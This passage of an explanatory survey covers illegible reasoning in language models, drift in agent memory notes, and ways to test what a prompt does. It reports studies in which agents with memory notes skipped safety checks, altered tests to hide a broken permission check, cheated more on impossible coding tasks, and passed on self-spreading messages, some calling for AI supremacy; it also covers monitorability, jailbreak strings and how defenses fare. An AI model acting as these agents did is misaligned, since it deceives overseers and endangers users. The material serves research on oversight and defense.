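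The drift was mild. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. After RLVR, Llama wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", although that was the price of the grooming, and still reached the right answer. The sentence is readable but misleading. In other examples, the RLVR versions restated every number in the problem before using it. This may delay the important calculation, which would make the answer harder to guess from the first half of the reasoning even if every sentence were clear.

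RLVR-trained versions of Llama and Gemma were also worse at predicting each other's answers than the fine-tuned versions. Sullivan and Koller take this to mean that each RLVR run drifted in its own direction. But the fine-tuned versions could also have been unusually good at predicting each other's answers because they had all been trained to imitate the same solutions.

### Strange reasoning in deployed models

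Larger models have produced much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that includes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" before returning to "Now final code steps". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

Some unusual reasoning is easier to understand than this. DeepSeek's developers found that their model R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese. When they penalized the switching, the reasoning became easier to read but performance fell, which Sullivan and Koller consider consistent with their theorem about reward. Sullivan and Koller also doubt that mixing languages is drift, because bilingual people do it too.

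Users of Anthropic's Claude models complain about dense wording even in ordinary output. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means "Only owners can merge". Some users now instruct models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for technical documents.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a similar change, describing Mythos 5's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

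Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 followed three weeks later. According to a passage from the card quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses*, the model produced somewhat more illegible thinking than other recent models. The text was generally not "fully inscrutable", but the model sometimes compressed its reasoning so heavily that it was hard to follow. That sounds more like BabelTele than like o3's repeated words.

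According to Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Its reasoning could be readable and still leave out what a reviewer needs to know.

### Does the illegible text do any work?

If illegible passages help a model solve problems, removing them lowers its performance, and training may encourage more of them. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found evidence that they help. According to Sullivan and Koller, performance fell considerably when Jose removed the illegible parts of the reasoning. But the removal also left reasoning that breaks off or skips a step, which the model would not normally write, and that alone could lower performance.

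There is also strong evidence that some of the gibberish in Jose's study came from a technical fault. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated Jose's test of DeepSeek's R1 model with a different hosting company, using the same code and 100 difficult science questions. GPT-4o rated how illegible each chain of thought was, with higher scores for less readable text:

| Result | Original host | New host |
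|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The model was supposed to be the same on both hosts, so the original host had probably set it up badly. Of the 60 answers whose reasoning scored 7 or more for illegibility, 42 were wrong. Hard questions could have caused both the gibberish and the errors, but the new host also did better on the questions with the most illegible reasoning, where 48% of its answers were wrong, compared with 78% of the original host's.

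Jose replied that this was convincing, and that the paper's evidence does not support some of its claims. But he defended part of the work, arguing that illegible reasoning could be less useful than clear reasoning and still be better than none. In another of his experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legible reasoning was not much more likely overall than illegible reasoning to lead to a correct answer. Nostalgebraist agreed that the new test does not rule out some benefit from the gibberish. He suspects there was almost none, but did not test this.

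Training could also produce useless text without any fault in the setup. RLVR rewards a successful attempt as a whole, so an odd word that appears in it becomes more likely along with the steps that mattered. Over many attempts, these accidents should mostly cancel out, but the reward does not remove the rest. The commenter who quoted o3 favors this kind of explanation, because repeating a word several times in a row is an inefficient way to reason.

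Sullivan and Koller checked that their small models used the reasoning they wrote. When they replaced it with reasoning from a different problem, the probability of the original answer typically fell by 0.3 to 0.7 in the RLVR versions of Llama and Gemma. But they replaced the whole chain of thought, so the fall doesn't show whether the unusual phrases contributed. Replacing only those phrases with plain English of the same meaning would be a better test, though someone would first have to work out what the phrases mean.

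## Whether agent memory could drift toward opaque text

Odd passages in a model's reasoning usually disappear once it has answered, but an agent's notes last longer because they are included in its later prompts. If the wording of those notes slowly came to steer the model in ways people couldn't detect by reading them, the effect could build up over months of use.

### The memory loop

A language model keeps no record of earlier conversations by itself. An agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a file editor, gets around this by storing text:

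1. The agent works on a task until it finishes or its prompt is nearly full.
2. It writes a note about what it learned, or a summary of the work so far.
3. The program that runs the agent stores this text, often in an ordinary file.
4. The agent or a separate model later rewrites, merges or deletes some of the stored text.
5. The program puts stored text into a later prompt, and the agent acts on it.

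An agent can replace the earlier part of a long task with a summary, which developers call compaction. It can also keep notes that carry over between tasks. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) use a typical setup based on OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. The agent starts each session with an empty conversation and two files, MEMORY.md for notes and SOUL.md for its personality and goals. The agent can edit both files, and the text of SOUL.md goes straight into the system prompt.

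An error in a fixed collection of documents affects only the answers that use it. In a memory loop, the agent writes new notes while it reads old ones, so errors can persist and accumulate, as Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*.

Biddulph, who worked with Carroll on the study of cheating instructions in GEPA's prompts, has argued that this kind of memory is a safety advantage. The agent learns without any change to its weights, and what it learns is in English, so anyone can check it for something objectionable. That would be impossible if the agent stored its memories as vectors. Developers also have practical reasons to keep the notes in English, because they are easier to debug and to move to a new model. Biddulph thinks this advantage could easily be lost, but that hidden messages in the notes are unlikely for now.

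The argument assumes that the notes stay readable and that reading them reveals what they do. Either assumption could fail without the other.

### What drift into gibberish would need

Most unreadable text has no useful effect on a model, so notes would not become both opaque and potent by accident. That would probably take four conditions:

- Models rewrite the notes many times, so small changes in wording can accumulate.
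- Something favors notes that lead to good results, either by keeping those notes or by training the model that writes them.
- Nothing penalizes wording that people can't follow.
- The model that reads the notes responds to odd wording as the writer's own model would.

Many agents rewrite their memory repeatedly. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names four memory systems that update their notes after every interaction.

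Selection by results is less common but growing. Lam and colleagues describe Memory-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach an agent when to add, update or delete a note, and DarwinMem, which keeps a pool of memories and applies "survival of the fittest" without training. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) says that memory systems trained entirely by reinforcement learning may eventually become dominant. But training an agent to decide when to store a note puts less pressure on the note's wording than training it to write the note.

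Few systems seem to penalize an agent for writing unreadable notes, although people who open the files may object to them. The model that reads the notes is often the one that wrote them, until the developer replaces it. Wording that depends on the old model would then probably lose much of its effect, since even suffixes found by gradient search rarely work on a different model.

### What trained writers produce

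Several developers have trained models to write summaries and rewarded them only for what happened afterwards. These systems nearly meet all four conditions.

Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor, is the best example from a commercial product. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the model pauses when its text reaches a fixed length, summarizes its work and continues from the summary. Training applies the final reward to every token the model wrote, including the summaries, so the model becomes more likely to write summaries that help and less likely to leave out something important.

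The summaries average about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for a carefully prompted baseline, and Cassano and Rush describe them as "human-readable". They print one in full, from a task to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. It has headings, file paths, a list of errors and a frank account of what still doesn't work. One garbled line begins "PIC was required to avoid", but the rest of it shows that the agent had to avoid PIC, a compiler setting. A programmer could follow the rest of the summary and would learn from it that the agent had altered the simulator the user supplied. This supports Biddulph's argument, although it is a single example that the company chose.

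In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained two open models in a similar way. Their method later became part of the training of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model. They deliberately gave no separate reward for summary quality. With the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, the summaries became longer and more detailed during training. When the team left summaries out of the training objective, the summaries became shorter. A detailed summary took up little of the 80,000-token prompt, so training gave the model little incentive to develop a shorthand.

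Neither team reports a test with human readers. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) provides a more objective measure for CAMG-RL, a system that trains an agent to store notes with ordinary shell commands. When it stored notes, the trained model's KL divergence from the original model averaged 0.216 per token. If the trained model had learned to write tokens that the original would have given a chance of about 1 in 22,000, each would add about 10 to the total divergence, so they could make up at most about 2% of the tokens. The notes could therefore contain an occasional strange word, but they can't have turned into gibberish.

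### A near-copy of the evil-twin objective

The setup in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) came closest to the conditions for drift. Cao and Xie trained one model to summarize the reasoning of a second, fixed model. The reward measured how well the summary preserved what the reasoning model would have written next, and did not depend on correct answers.

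They had the reasoning model write eight continuations from its full reasoning, then measured how much less likely each token became when the summary replaced that reasoning. The average drop in log-probability estimates a KL divergence, the quantity that Melamed and colleagues minimized to find evil twins.

Cao and Xie had to adjust this reward because it strongly favored copying the last part of the reasoning over summarizing all of it. They gave more weight to the tokens that a model predicts badly from such a copy. They also gave no credit for doing better than the full reasoning, so such gains could not make up for losses elsewhere.

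The trained summaries were readable, unlike evil twins. In one test, the reasoning model had to solve 64 multiplication problems in order, with a summary every 2,048 tokens. It solved 82% of them with the trained summarizer, 73% with an untrained one and 47% with no summaries. 90% of the trained summaries recorded which problems were finished, compared with 52% of the untrained ones.

On other tasks, Cao and Xie used fixed programs to extract facts from the reasoning and the summaries. The programs measured how many facts a summary kept and how many of its own items were missing from the reasoning or contradicted it:

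| Task | Facts kept, untrained | Facts kept, trained | Unsupported items, untrained | Unsupported items, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B model | 22% | 27% | 30% | 7% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B model | 23% | 24% | 32% | 16% |
| Zebra (logic puzzle) | 23% | 38% | 21% | 7% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 53% | 59% | 3% | 1% |
| Futoshiki (number puzzle) | 33% | 57% | 12% | 2% |

A simple program found more facts in the summaries, which it could not have done if they had turned into a private code. But these figures don't cover all of the text or show how easily a person could follow it.

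Melamed and colleagues' search and Cao and Xie's training had nearly the same goal but produced very different text, probably because they generated candidates differently. GCG, the search method, swaps single tokens without regard for grammar, while Cao and Xie's summarizer was a language model that already wrote English. The summarizer also trained for only 80 steps, writing about 20,000 summaries across all its questions, while a typical GCG run tests 256,000 versions of a single string.

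There seems to be no documented case of an agent's notes drifting into gibberish without someone deliberately searching for such text. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because strange wording has appeared in the reasoning of models trained for much longer. The same model often writes both the reasoning and the notes, so strange wording could spread from one to the other. Composer has separate space to think before it writes a summary, which may keep some strange wording out of the summary.

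### How small effects add up

Notes could also stay fluent while their wording gained hidden effects. Each effect might be too small to notice, as with the cues in model hypnosis, so the total would depend on whether the effects reinforced or cancelled each other.

Suppose an agent's prompt contains 100 notes, and each raises or lowers the log-odds of a particular action by 0.1. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total change averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 · √100, or 1. If all the notes push the same way, the total change is 10.

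Between these extremes, if a share p of n notes pushes upward and each note has an effect e, the total has

average = n · e · (2p − 1),
standard deviation = 2e · √(n · p · (1 − p)).

The table shows the results for 100 notes, with an action that would otherwise have a probability of 6%:

| Notes that push upward | Average total | Standard deviation | Probability at the average |
|---|---|---|---|
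| 50% | 0 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 52.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 60% | 2 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 99.93% |

The average grows in proportion to the number of notes, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With 1,000 notes and a share of 52.5%, the average would be 5 and the standard deviation about 3.2.

Ordinary use would probably select only weakly for helpful notes. A program might try each new note on one task and keep it if the agent succeeds. If the agent has a 50% chance of success without the note, a note that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success raises that chance to 52.5%, and one that subtracts 0.1 lowers it to 47.5%. When the two kinds are equally common at first, 52.5% of the notes the program keeps will be helpful. Judging a single note reliably would take far more data, about 3,200 runs with the note and 3,200 without it for the difference to reach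 two standard errors.

This kind of selection also favors success at the task, which the developer wants. Effects on unrelated behavior would still be random in direction, unless the same wording influenced both that behavior and task success, or the measure of success was flawed.

The assumption that the effects point in random directions may be wrong. One model often writes all of an agent's notes, and if it makes the same mistake every time, the effects can point the same way without any selection.

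### Notes that are broader than the request

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) reports a mistake of this kind. The researchers gave agents 20 harmless coding tasks, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent then finished the task and wrote a note for future sessions.

The researchers loaded each note into a new session with a much riskier task, such as changing where a company sends its payments. In every scenario, looking around or running a check would have revealed a reason not to go ahead. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the required check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of trials, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%.

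The notes were in plain English. One recorded that the user did not want the agent to ask for confirmation before acting, and ended with "Just proceed." A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the original instruction. On average, they were about two levels too broad on a five-level scale that runs from permission for a single action to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people.

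A careful reader of that note would expect the agent to ask fewer questions, so the note's effect is partly predictable from its text. But the agents also skipped safety checks they could have run without asking anyone, which is harder to foresee. Ratings of how broad the notes were did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely, and Liang and colleagues conclude that checking the text of notes is not enough.

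Other notes had effects further from their apparent meaning. Some users described a setback that happened because feedback had missed errors, and the agents recorded a preference for rigor. When given 40 sound arguments, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws 60% of the time with those notes and about 1% of the time without them.

In another experiment, agents first updated software tests that were out of date. They then worked on cases where the test was correct but the program had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to unknown users. With notes from ten of the earlier repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test in a way that hid the defect 82% of the time. The rate was 3% with no memory and 1% with transcripts of the same repairs, so the harm came from the notes rather than from exposure to the repairs.

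The pattern varied between models. On a separate benchmark of impossible coding tasks, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Raw transcripts could also cause harm in the payment-style tasks, though usually less than notes did. Liang and colleagues designed those tasks to expose the problem, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

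### Personal preferences in professional tasks

The memories in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) have even less to do with the task. For instance, a memory that the user skims novels could make an agent choose "quick" over "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalog. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, such memories pushed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings toward worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories of similar length.

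Dabas and colleagues had a model revise each scenario up to four times to maximize the effect on GPT-5.2, so the results are close to worst cases. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. To remove this overlap, the team replaced each scenario's memories with those from another scenario about the same trait. The excess effect over neutral memories fell by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4, so the shared words explained only part of it.

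The memories mostly seem to act through their meaning. In Llama-3.3-70B, they moved the model's activations in the same direction as explicit instructions to save time or money did. A reader could probably guess that a note about impatience makes an agent hurry, but would find it harder to guess that the note will affect a product catalog.

Memory programs can make this worse. When Dabas and colleagues conveyed the preferences in simulated conversations, three widely used programs often stored them without their personal context. For example, "skims novels" can become a general preference for speed, and the agent then lacks the information to recognize that the preference is irrelevant.

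### What repeated rewriting does

If one rewrite makes a note too broad, each later rewrite can remove more of its limits. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 19 puzzles that require inferring a rule from colored grids, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each one. By the tenth round, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. It still solved all of them when it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, so the repeated updates probably caused the decline.

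The fall from 100% exaggerates the harm, because the team chose puzzles the model had already solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. In the team's better test, which used 33 puzzles with ten attempts at each, accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of notes and 38.5% after ten rounds.

More capable models had similar problems when they managed their own notes:

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
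|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best result is the highest of several measurements, so later scores would probably be somewhat lower by chance alone. Claude Sonnet 5 also finished above its score without memory. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points below their scores without memory, and an unusually lucky best result cannot explain that gap.

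Zhang's web article *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* reproduces two versions of a note about recoloring the largest object in a grid. The first version includes an instruction to compute a measure such as "max size". After 50 rounds, the note refers instead to "a derived per-object numeric attribute". It is still grammatical English, but it no longer specifies that the attribute is size.

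Zhang's explanation is that each rewrite is a new sample from the model, based on the previous one. Specific details are the least predictable part of a note, so they are the most likely to disappear, and the text gradually becomes the kind of good lesson the model is likely to write. If so, rewriting without selection pushes notes away from gibberish and toward bland, predictable prose.

Keeping the original records avoids much of this damage. On several benchmarks, agents that read raw logs of earlier tasks did about as well as agents that read lessons drawn from them. When agents could choose, they mostly kept the logs. But they can't keep adding logs forever, because the prompt has a limited length.

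### A memory that changed nothing measurable

Most stored facts may have no noticeable effect. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six recent OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the models received the same ten search results in shuffled order, and their memory was either empty or held one short description of the user.

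Averaged across the models, a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect on which sources were cited, but relevant memories had clear effects. A memory naming a publisher the user liked raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity raised citations of an article with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 points.

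These effects mostly follow from what the memories mean, although the user may not know that the agent is applying them. The houseplant result is good evidence that not every stray sentence can noticeably change an agent's behavior.

Hagar's results don't rule out effects as small as those in the 100-note calculation. A change of 0.1 in log-odds moves a probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is less than the margins of error of about 4 points for the main citation measures. Hagar also tested only one irrelevant memory. Testing whether many small effects add up would require prompts with dozens of such memories, chosen to push in the same direction.

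### Spread from one agent to another

Agents also exchange messages, so text that affects one agent could end up in another's memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied messages that spread openly between agents, by persuading an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. They created the messages with an evolutionary search, in which a language model varied the candidates and the researchers kept the ones that spread best.

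In one experiment, a single agent had such a message in its system prompt and shared a coding project with five others. The researchers counted an agent as converted if its memory file clearly promoted the message's idea. An idea about protecting whales spread in separate groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Calls for AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash and some other models, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

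In another experiment, pairs of agents met briefly and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could survive only in their files. For messages that asked agents to perform an action, agents with the text in SOUL.md passed it on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents with it in other files. Agents often overlooked the other files when they started again.

The ideas changed as agents retold them. A message about American dominance turned into a remark about the Linux systems the agents ran on, and a message about AI rights lost its political demands. Some ideas lost their original content but spread as well as before. The evolutionary search countered this with instructions for agents to copy the text word for word. A language model proposed the changes in this search, and the evolved messages stayed readable, like GEPA's prompts, even under strong selection for spreading.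 Their English was odd, though, with a recognizable style and many words such as "resonance" and "echoes".

Adding a paragraph to SOUL.md that warned about self-spreading ideas stopped almost all of this. The agents resisted the messages even after the researchers ran the search again to overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the sender to remove the text from its own files. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, the researchers found several attempts at this kind of spread but no sign that any had been very successful.

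The warning works because the message has to include an explicit request, which a hidden cue doesn't need. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker et al., 2026) studies how an agent can shift the dispositions of the agents it talks to without either side noticing. It draws on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference, such as one for owls, to another through unrelated numbers. A general warning would probably help less against hidden cues, because an agent can't reject a message whose effect it doesn't recognize. But these cues can depend heavily on the model, so they might not spread far among agents that run on different models.

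Papadopoulos and colleagues also mention earlier work on unreadable strings that make a model repeat them as soon as they enter its prompt. These strings spread well, but they stop the agent from doing anything else, so someone would soon notice.

### Which form of drift is likelier

In agent memory, readable notes that no longer state their original limits are a much more likely problem than gibberish. Such notes can appear after a single session, without special training or an attacker, and the writer's habits can bias many of them in the same direction. Further rewriting tends to remove more of the details an agent needs to judge when a note applies.

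It is harder to assess whether memory could drift toward fluent notes whose hidden effects all push the reader in the same direction. Model hypnosis shows that such text exists, but researchers had to select it from thousands of measured prompts. Selection through everyday success and failure would be much slower, though reinforcement learning could combine evidence from many thousands of runs. Nobody seems to have tested whether a trained note writer's choice of words, apart from the facts it includes, changes what the reader does.

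Opaque notes would become more likely if developers trained models on note writing for as long as they train them on reasoning, and penalized them for every token. A dense shorthand like BabelTele would probably appear before gibberish, because it is closer to what models already write. Reviewers would at least notice that they couldn't read such a note, but they could miss that a normal-looking note no longer included its original limits.

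## How to test what a text does when reading it is not enough

A reviewer who can't tell what an agent's note or any other prompt will make a model do can test it instead. Some tests use only the text, some require running the model, and others require access to its internals:

| Test | What it needs | What it gives | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The text and any language model | A score for how improbable the text is | Unreadable strings |
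| Deletion or paraphrase | The model's outputs | The change in behavior after an edit | Unreadable strings, some effects of wording, and lines with unexpected consequences |
| Comparison with neutral text | The model's outputs | The size of the effect on a chosen behavior | Any effect on that behavior |
| Trait scores | The model's activations | An estimate of traits such as flattery | Mainly readable prompts with unexpected consequences |
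| Search for a readable equivalent | The model's gradients | A plain-language prompt with a similar effect | Possibly any effect, but with little evidence so far for unreadable strings |

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags a text if a language model assigns it too low a probability. In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, as Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) recount in *Breaking the Assumptions*. Some harmless prompts also exceeded the threshold, so Alon and Kamfonas added a classifier that took the prompt's length into account.

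A perplexity filter can score the whole prompt or one stretch at a time. *Broken-Token* (2025) traces both versions to work by Jain and colleagues in 2023. Scoring stretches separately is useful because a prompt's perplexity is an average over its tokens. If a prompt has 180 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 15 and a 20-token string with a perplexity of 100,000, the whole prompt scores only about 36, but a filter that checks ten tokens at a time will find the string.

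Neither version helps with fluent text. Pratap and colleagues tested a ten-token filter on 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, using five thresholds and six recent open models. It flagged nothing in 3,000 checks, though these covered only 100 different prompts. This is unsurprising because the prompts are ordinary prose that works through its meaning rather than through hidden cues, and the filter measures only fluency. Even the compressed BabelTele texts, with an average perplexity of 177, would mostly pass a threshold of 1,000.

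### Edits that should not matter

Deletion and paraphrase tests compare a model's behavior before and after a small edit. If deleting a stray symbol or rewording a sentence changes the answer, the effect depended on more than the meaning. Unreadable strings usually stop working after such edits because the search that produced them optimized one exact sequence of tokens. SmoothLLM uses this weakness as a defense by making several copies of a prompt, randomly changing some characters in each, and following the majority of the results. The SmoothLLM paper reports that changing 10% of the characters reduced the GCG attack's success rate to below 1%.

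The readable jailbreak prompts of Pratap and colleagues were much less sensitive to edits. They worked in 13.3% of attempts with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% when a model reworded each prompt seven times. These differences are probably mostly noise, because the rate also changed in the runs with a perplexity filter that never flagged anything. In those runs it was 11.5% overall, and 11% instead of 24% for one model, Phi-4. A single comparison can therefore mislead, so a tester should run both versions many times.

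If a prompt still works after it is reworded, this suggests that its effect comes from its meaning. That result is useful for understanding the prompt, even though it is a failure when rewording is meant to block harmful requests.

Stacked cues are an exception. Suppose the wording of each sentence in a 20-sentence story adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes". Together the sentences raise the probability of "yes" from 6% to 99.93%. Deleting one lowers it only to 99.88%, and a tester who saw only the model's answers would need about 70,000 from each version to detect the difference reliably. A tester who could read the model's probabilities would see immediately that the log-odds had fallen by 0.5, but might dismiss the change as small.

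Rewording a random half of the sentences would still leave the probability of "yes" at about 90%. Rewording all of them should bring it back to about 6% on average, provided the new wordings don't also make "yes" more likely. But paraphrasing can't remove a cue that is part of the content. A faithful rewording of a list of animals still contains the same animals, and Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that the animals' effects persisted when only the surrounding text changed. They suggest averaging a model's predictions over many equivalent versions of a prompt, but regard detecting and removing stacked cues as an unsolved problem.

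Deleting whole lines can also identify plain instructions with unexpected consequences, as it did for xAI with Grok. The result is harder to interpret when other lines have the same effect. For example, after a model had edited GEPA's prompts, some lines still encouraged cheating.

### Comparison with neutral text

Adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answers. Boix-Adsera and Tessler observed that even random animal lists, typos and metadata noticeably changed how often many reasoning models gave each answer. A tester therefore needs to compare a text with neutral text of the same length and format to separate the effect of its content from the effect of adding text.

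If ℓ is the log-odds of the behavior of interest, the total change splits into two parts:

ℓ(text) − ℓ(nothing) = [ℓ(text) − ℓ(neutral)] + [ℓ(neutral) − ℓ(nothing)].

Suppose an agent skips a check 6% of the time without a note, 15% of the time with a neutral note and 32% of the time with a suspicious one. The log-odds are about −2.75, −1.75 and −0.75, so half of the suspicious note's increase of 2 comes from adding any note at all.

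The test needs many neutral texts, because neutral texts also differ from each other. If the log-odds for many neutral notes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the suspicious note is two standard deviations above their average, and about one neutral note in 44 would score that high by chance. Random versions of the same template make a good comparison. Boix-Adsera and Tessler's selected prompts stand out clearly from them, since the two extremes are about ten standard deviations apart.

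This comparison works no matter how the text produces its effect. Hagar's houseplant memory, for example, made it possible to compare relevant memories with an irrelevant one. But the tester has to choose which behavior to measure, and a hidden effect may appear in one they didn't think to check.

Some tests don't require the text. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a monitor that regularly asks a chatbot about selected topics and reports when the distribution of its answers shifts, for instance because the provider has changed the system prompt. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-Box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, a simple classifier used the probabilities of a model's answers to follow-up questions, and could reliably distinguish a normal model from one whose system prompt made it answer incorrectly or put bugs in code. Both methods can show that something has changed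 a model's behavior, but not which part of the prompt was responsible.

### Measurements inside the model

A classifier run on a model's activations can recognize many optimized prompts before the model writes anything, but it doesn't show what the prompts do. Other methods estimate particular traits. For example, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool that scores a chatbot's system prompt for eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree with the user).

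For each trait, they averaged a small Llama model's activations separately over answers that showed the trait and answers that showed its opposite. The difference between the two averages is a direction, like the refusal direction. The tool measures how far the activations at the prompt's last token lie along this direction.

To check the scores, the researchers had another model write prompts that expressed each trait at five levels. The requested level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, but only 34% for the tendency to make things up. This shows that the scores reflect what a prompt asks for, which is less useful than knowing how the chatbot will behave. The scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences, so the tool would probably do badly on unreadable strings.

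*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) comes closer to predicting behavior. It uses the prompt's activations to forecast the answer's activations, then estimates from the forecast whether the answer will involve, for example, deception or self-harm. The forecasts improved as the training data covered more prompts, which suggests they would be worse for text unlike anything in the training data, such as a string found by gradient search.

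### Putting a hidden effect into words

Translating a hidden effect into a prompt that people can read would be more useful. Hu and colleagues tried this with a method called SALVE in their September 2026 study of subliminal learning. They told Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and had it write 10,000 number sequences for each animal. They then used SALVE to try to recover the instruction from the numbers.

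The search looks for the system prompt that makes the number sequences most likely. In theory, with unlimited data, the original instruction is the best answer, for the same reason that an evil twin's loss is lowest when its KL divergence is zero. SALVE approximates this answer by training a soft prompt and asking the model to put that prompt into words.

The model often ignores the soft prompt and repeats something generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the written version one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it generates 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts, tests all 64 results on 256 number sequences, and keeps the best four. It returns the best draft from any round.

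Hu and colleagues ran each method five times per animal. The loss in the table is the average negative log-probability of new number sequences, and the last column gives how often the model named the animal as its favorite when it received the recovered prompt:

| Prompt | Loss | Prompts that named the animal | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
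| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

LARGO, an earlier method, also puts a soft prompt into words, but without the sentence-by-sentence search. That search wasn't essential here, because choosing the best of many complete answers also produced the animal's name 18 times.

GBDA's strings closed 63% of the gap in loss between no prompt and the original instruction, compared with 76% for SALVE, but had almost no effect on the model's favorite animal. A string can therefore reproduce much of a prompt's effect on one kind of request but little of it on another.

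The other methods did much better when the pattern was visible. In a separate test, the instruction was to use only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. OPRO's prompts mentioned the rule in all five runs and GCG's in four. So these methods struggled with the animals largely because the data gave no obvious clue.

### Where the method fails

SALVE was much less reliable when Hu and colleagues created the preference by changing the model's activations instead of giving it an instruction. Only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, such a prompt was among the candidates, but SALVE returned one that fit the numbers better. Hu and colleagues suggest that a single prompt may not be able to express everything a change inside the model can do.

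Even 22 is generous, because any prompt that mentioned the animal counted as a success. One of these prompts asks whether dogs should be neutered, and another lists eagles alongside owls, falcons and hawks. A reader would learn little about the model's preference from either.

Hu and colleagues also tried SALVE on preference-training data. Other researchers had found a way to select pairs of ordinary-looking replies that together make a model sycophantic. To see whether the recovered prompts revealed this, Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read each prompt and make five guesses about what the training would change. For 9 of the 15 prompts, at least one guess was right in 80% or more of the attempts. But the prompts could vary greatly between runs on the same data. One told the model to obey and agree with everything, while another told it to be mean.

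A reviewer could test a suspicious prompt by collecting the model's answers with that prompt and running SALVE on them. The study doesn't show how well this would work for an unreadable string, because the instructions SALVE recovered most reliably were originally plain sentences. The reviewer would also have to check that the model behaves the same way with the recovered prompt, since SALVE can invent content.

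### Measuring whether people can predict an effect

Whether an effect is hidden depends on what readers would predict, so researchers need to measure those predictions too. A good experiment would have these steps:

1. Collect unreadable strings, prompts built from stacked cues, ordinary instructions and neutral texts. Choose them without looking for surprising results.
2. Measure how much each text changes the log-odds of several behaviors, compared with neutral text of the same length.
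3. Show readers the text and describe the behavior, but don't show them any outputs.
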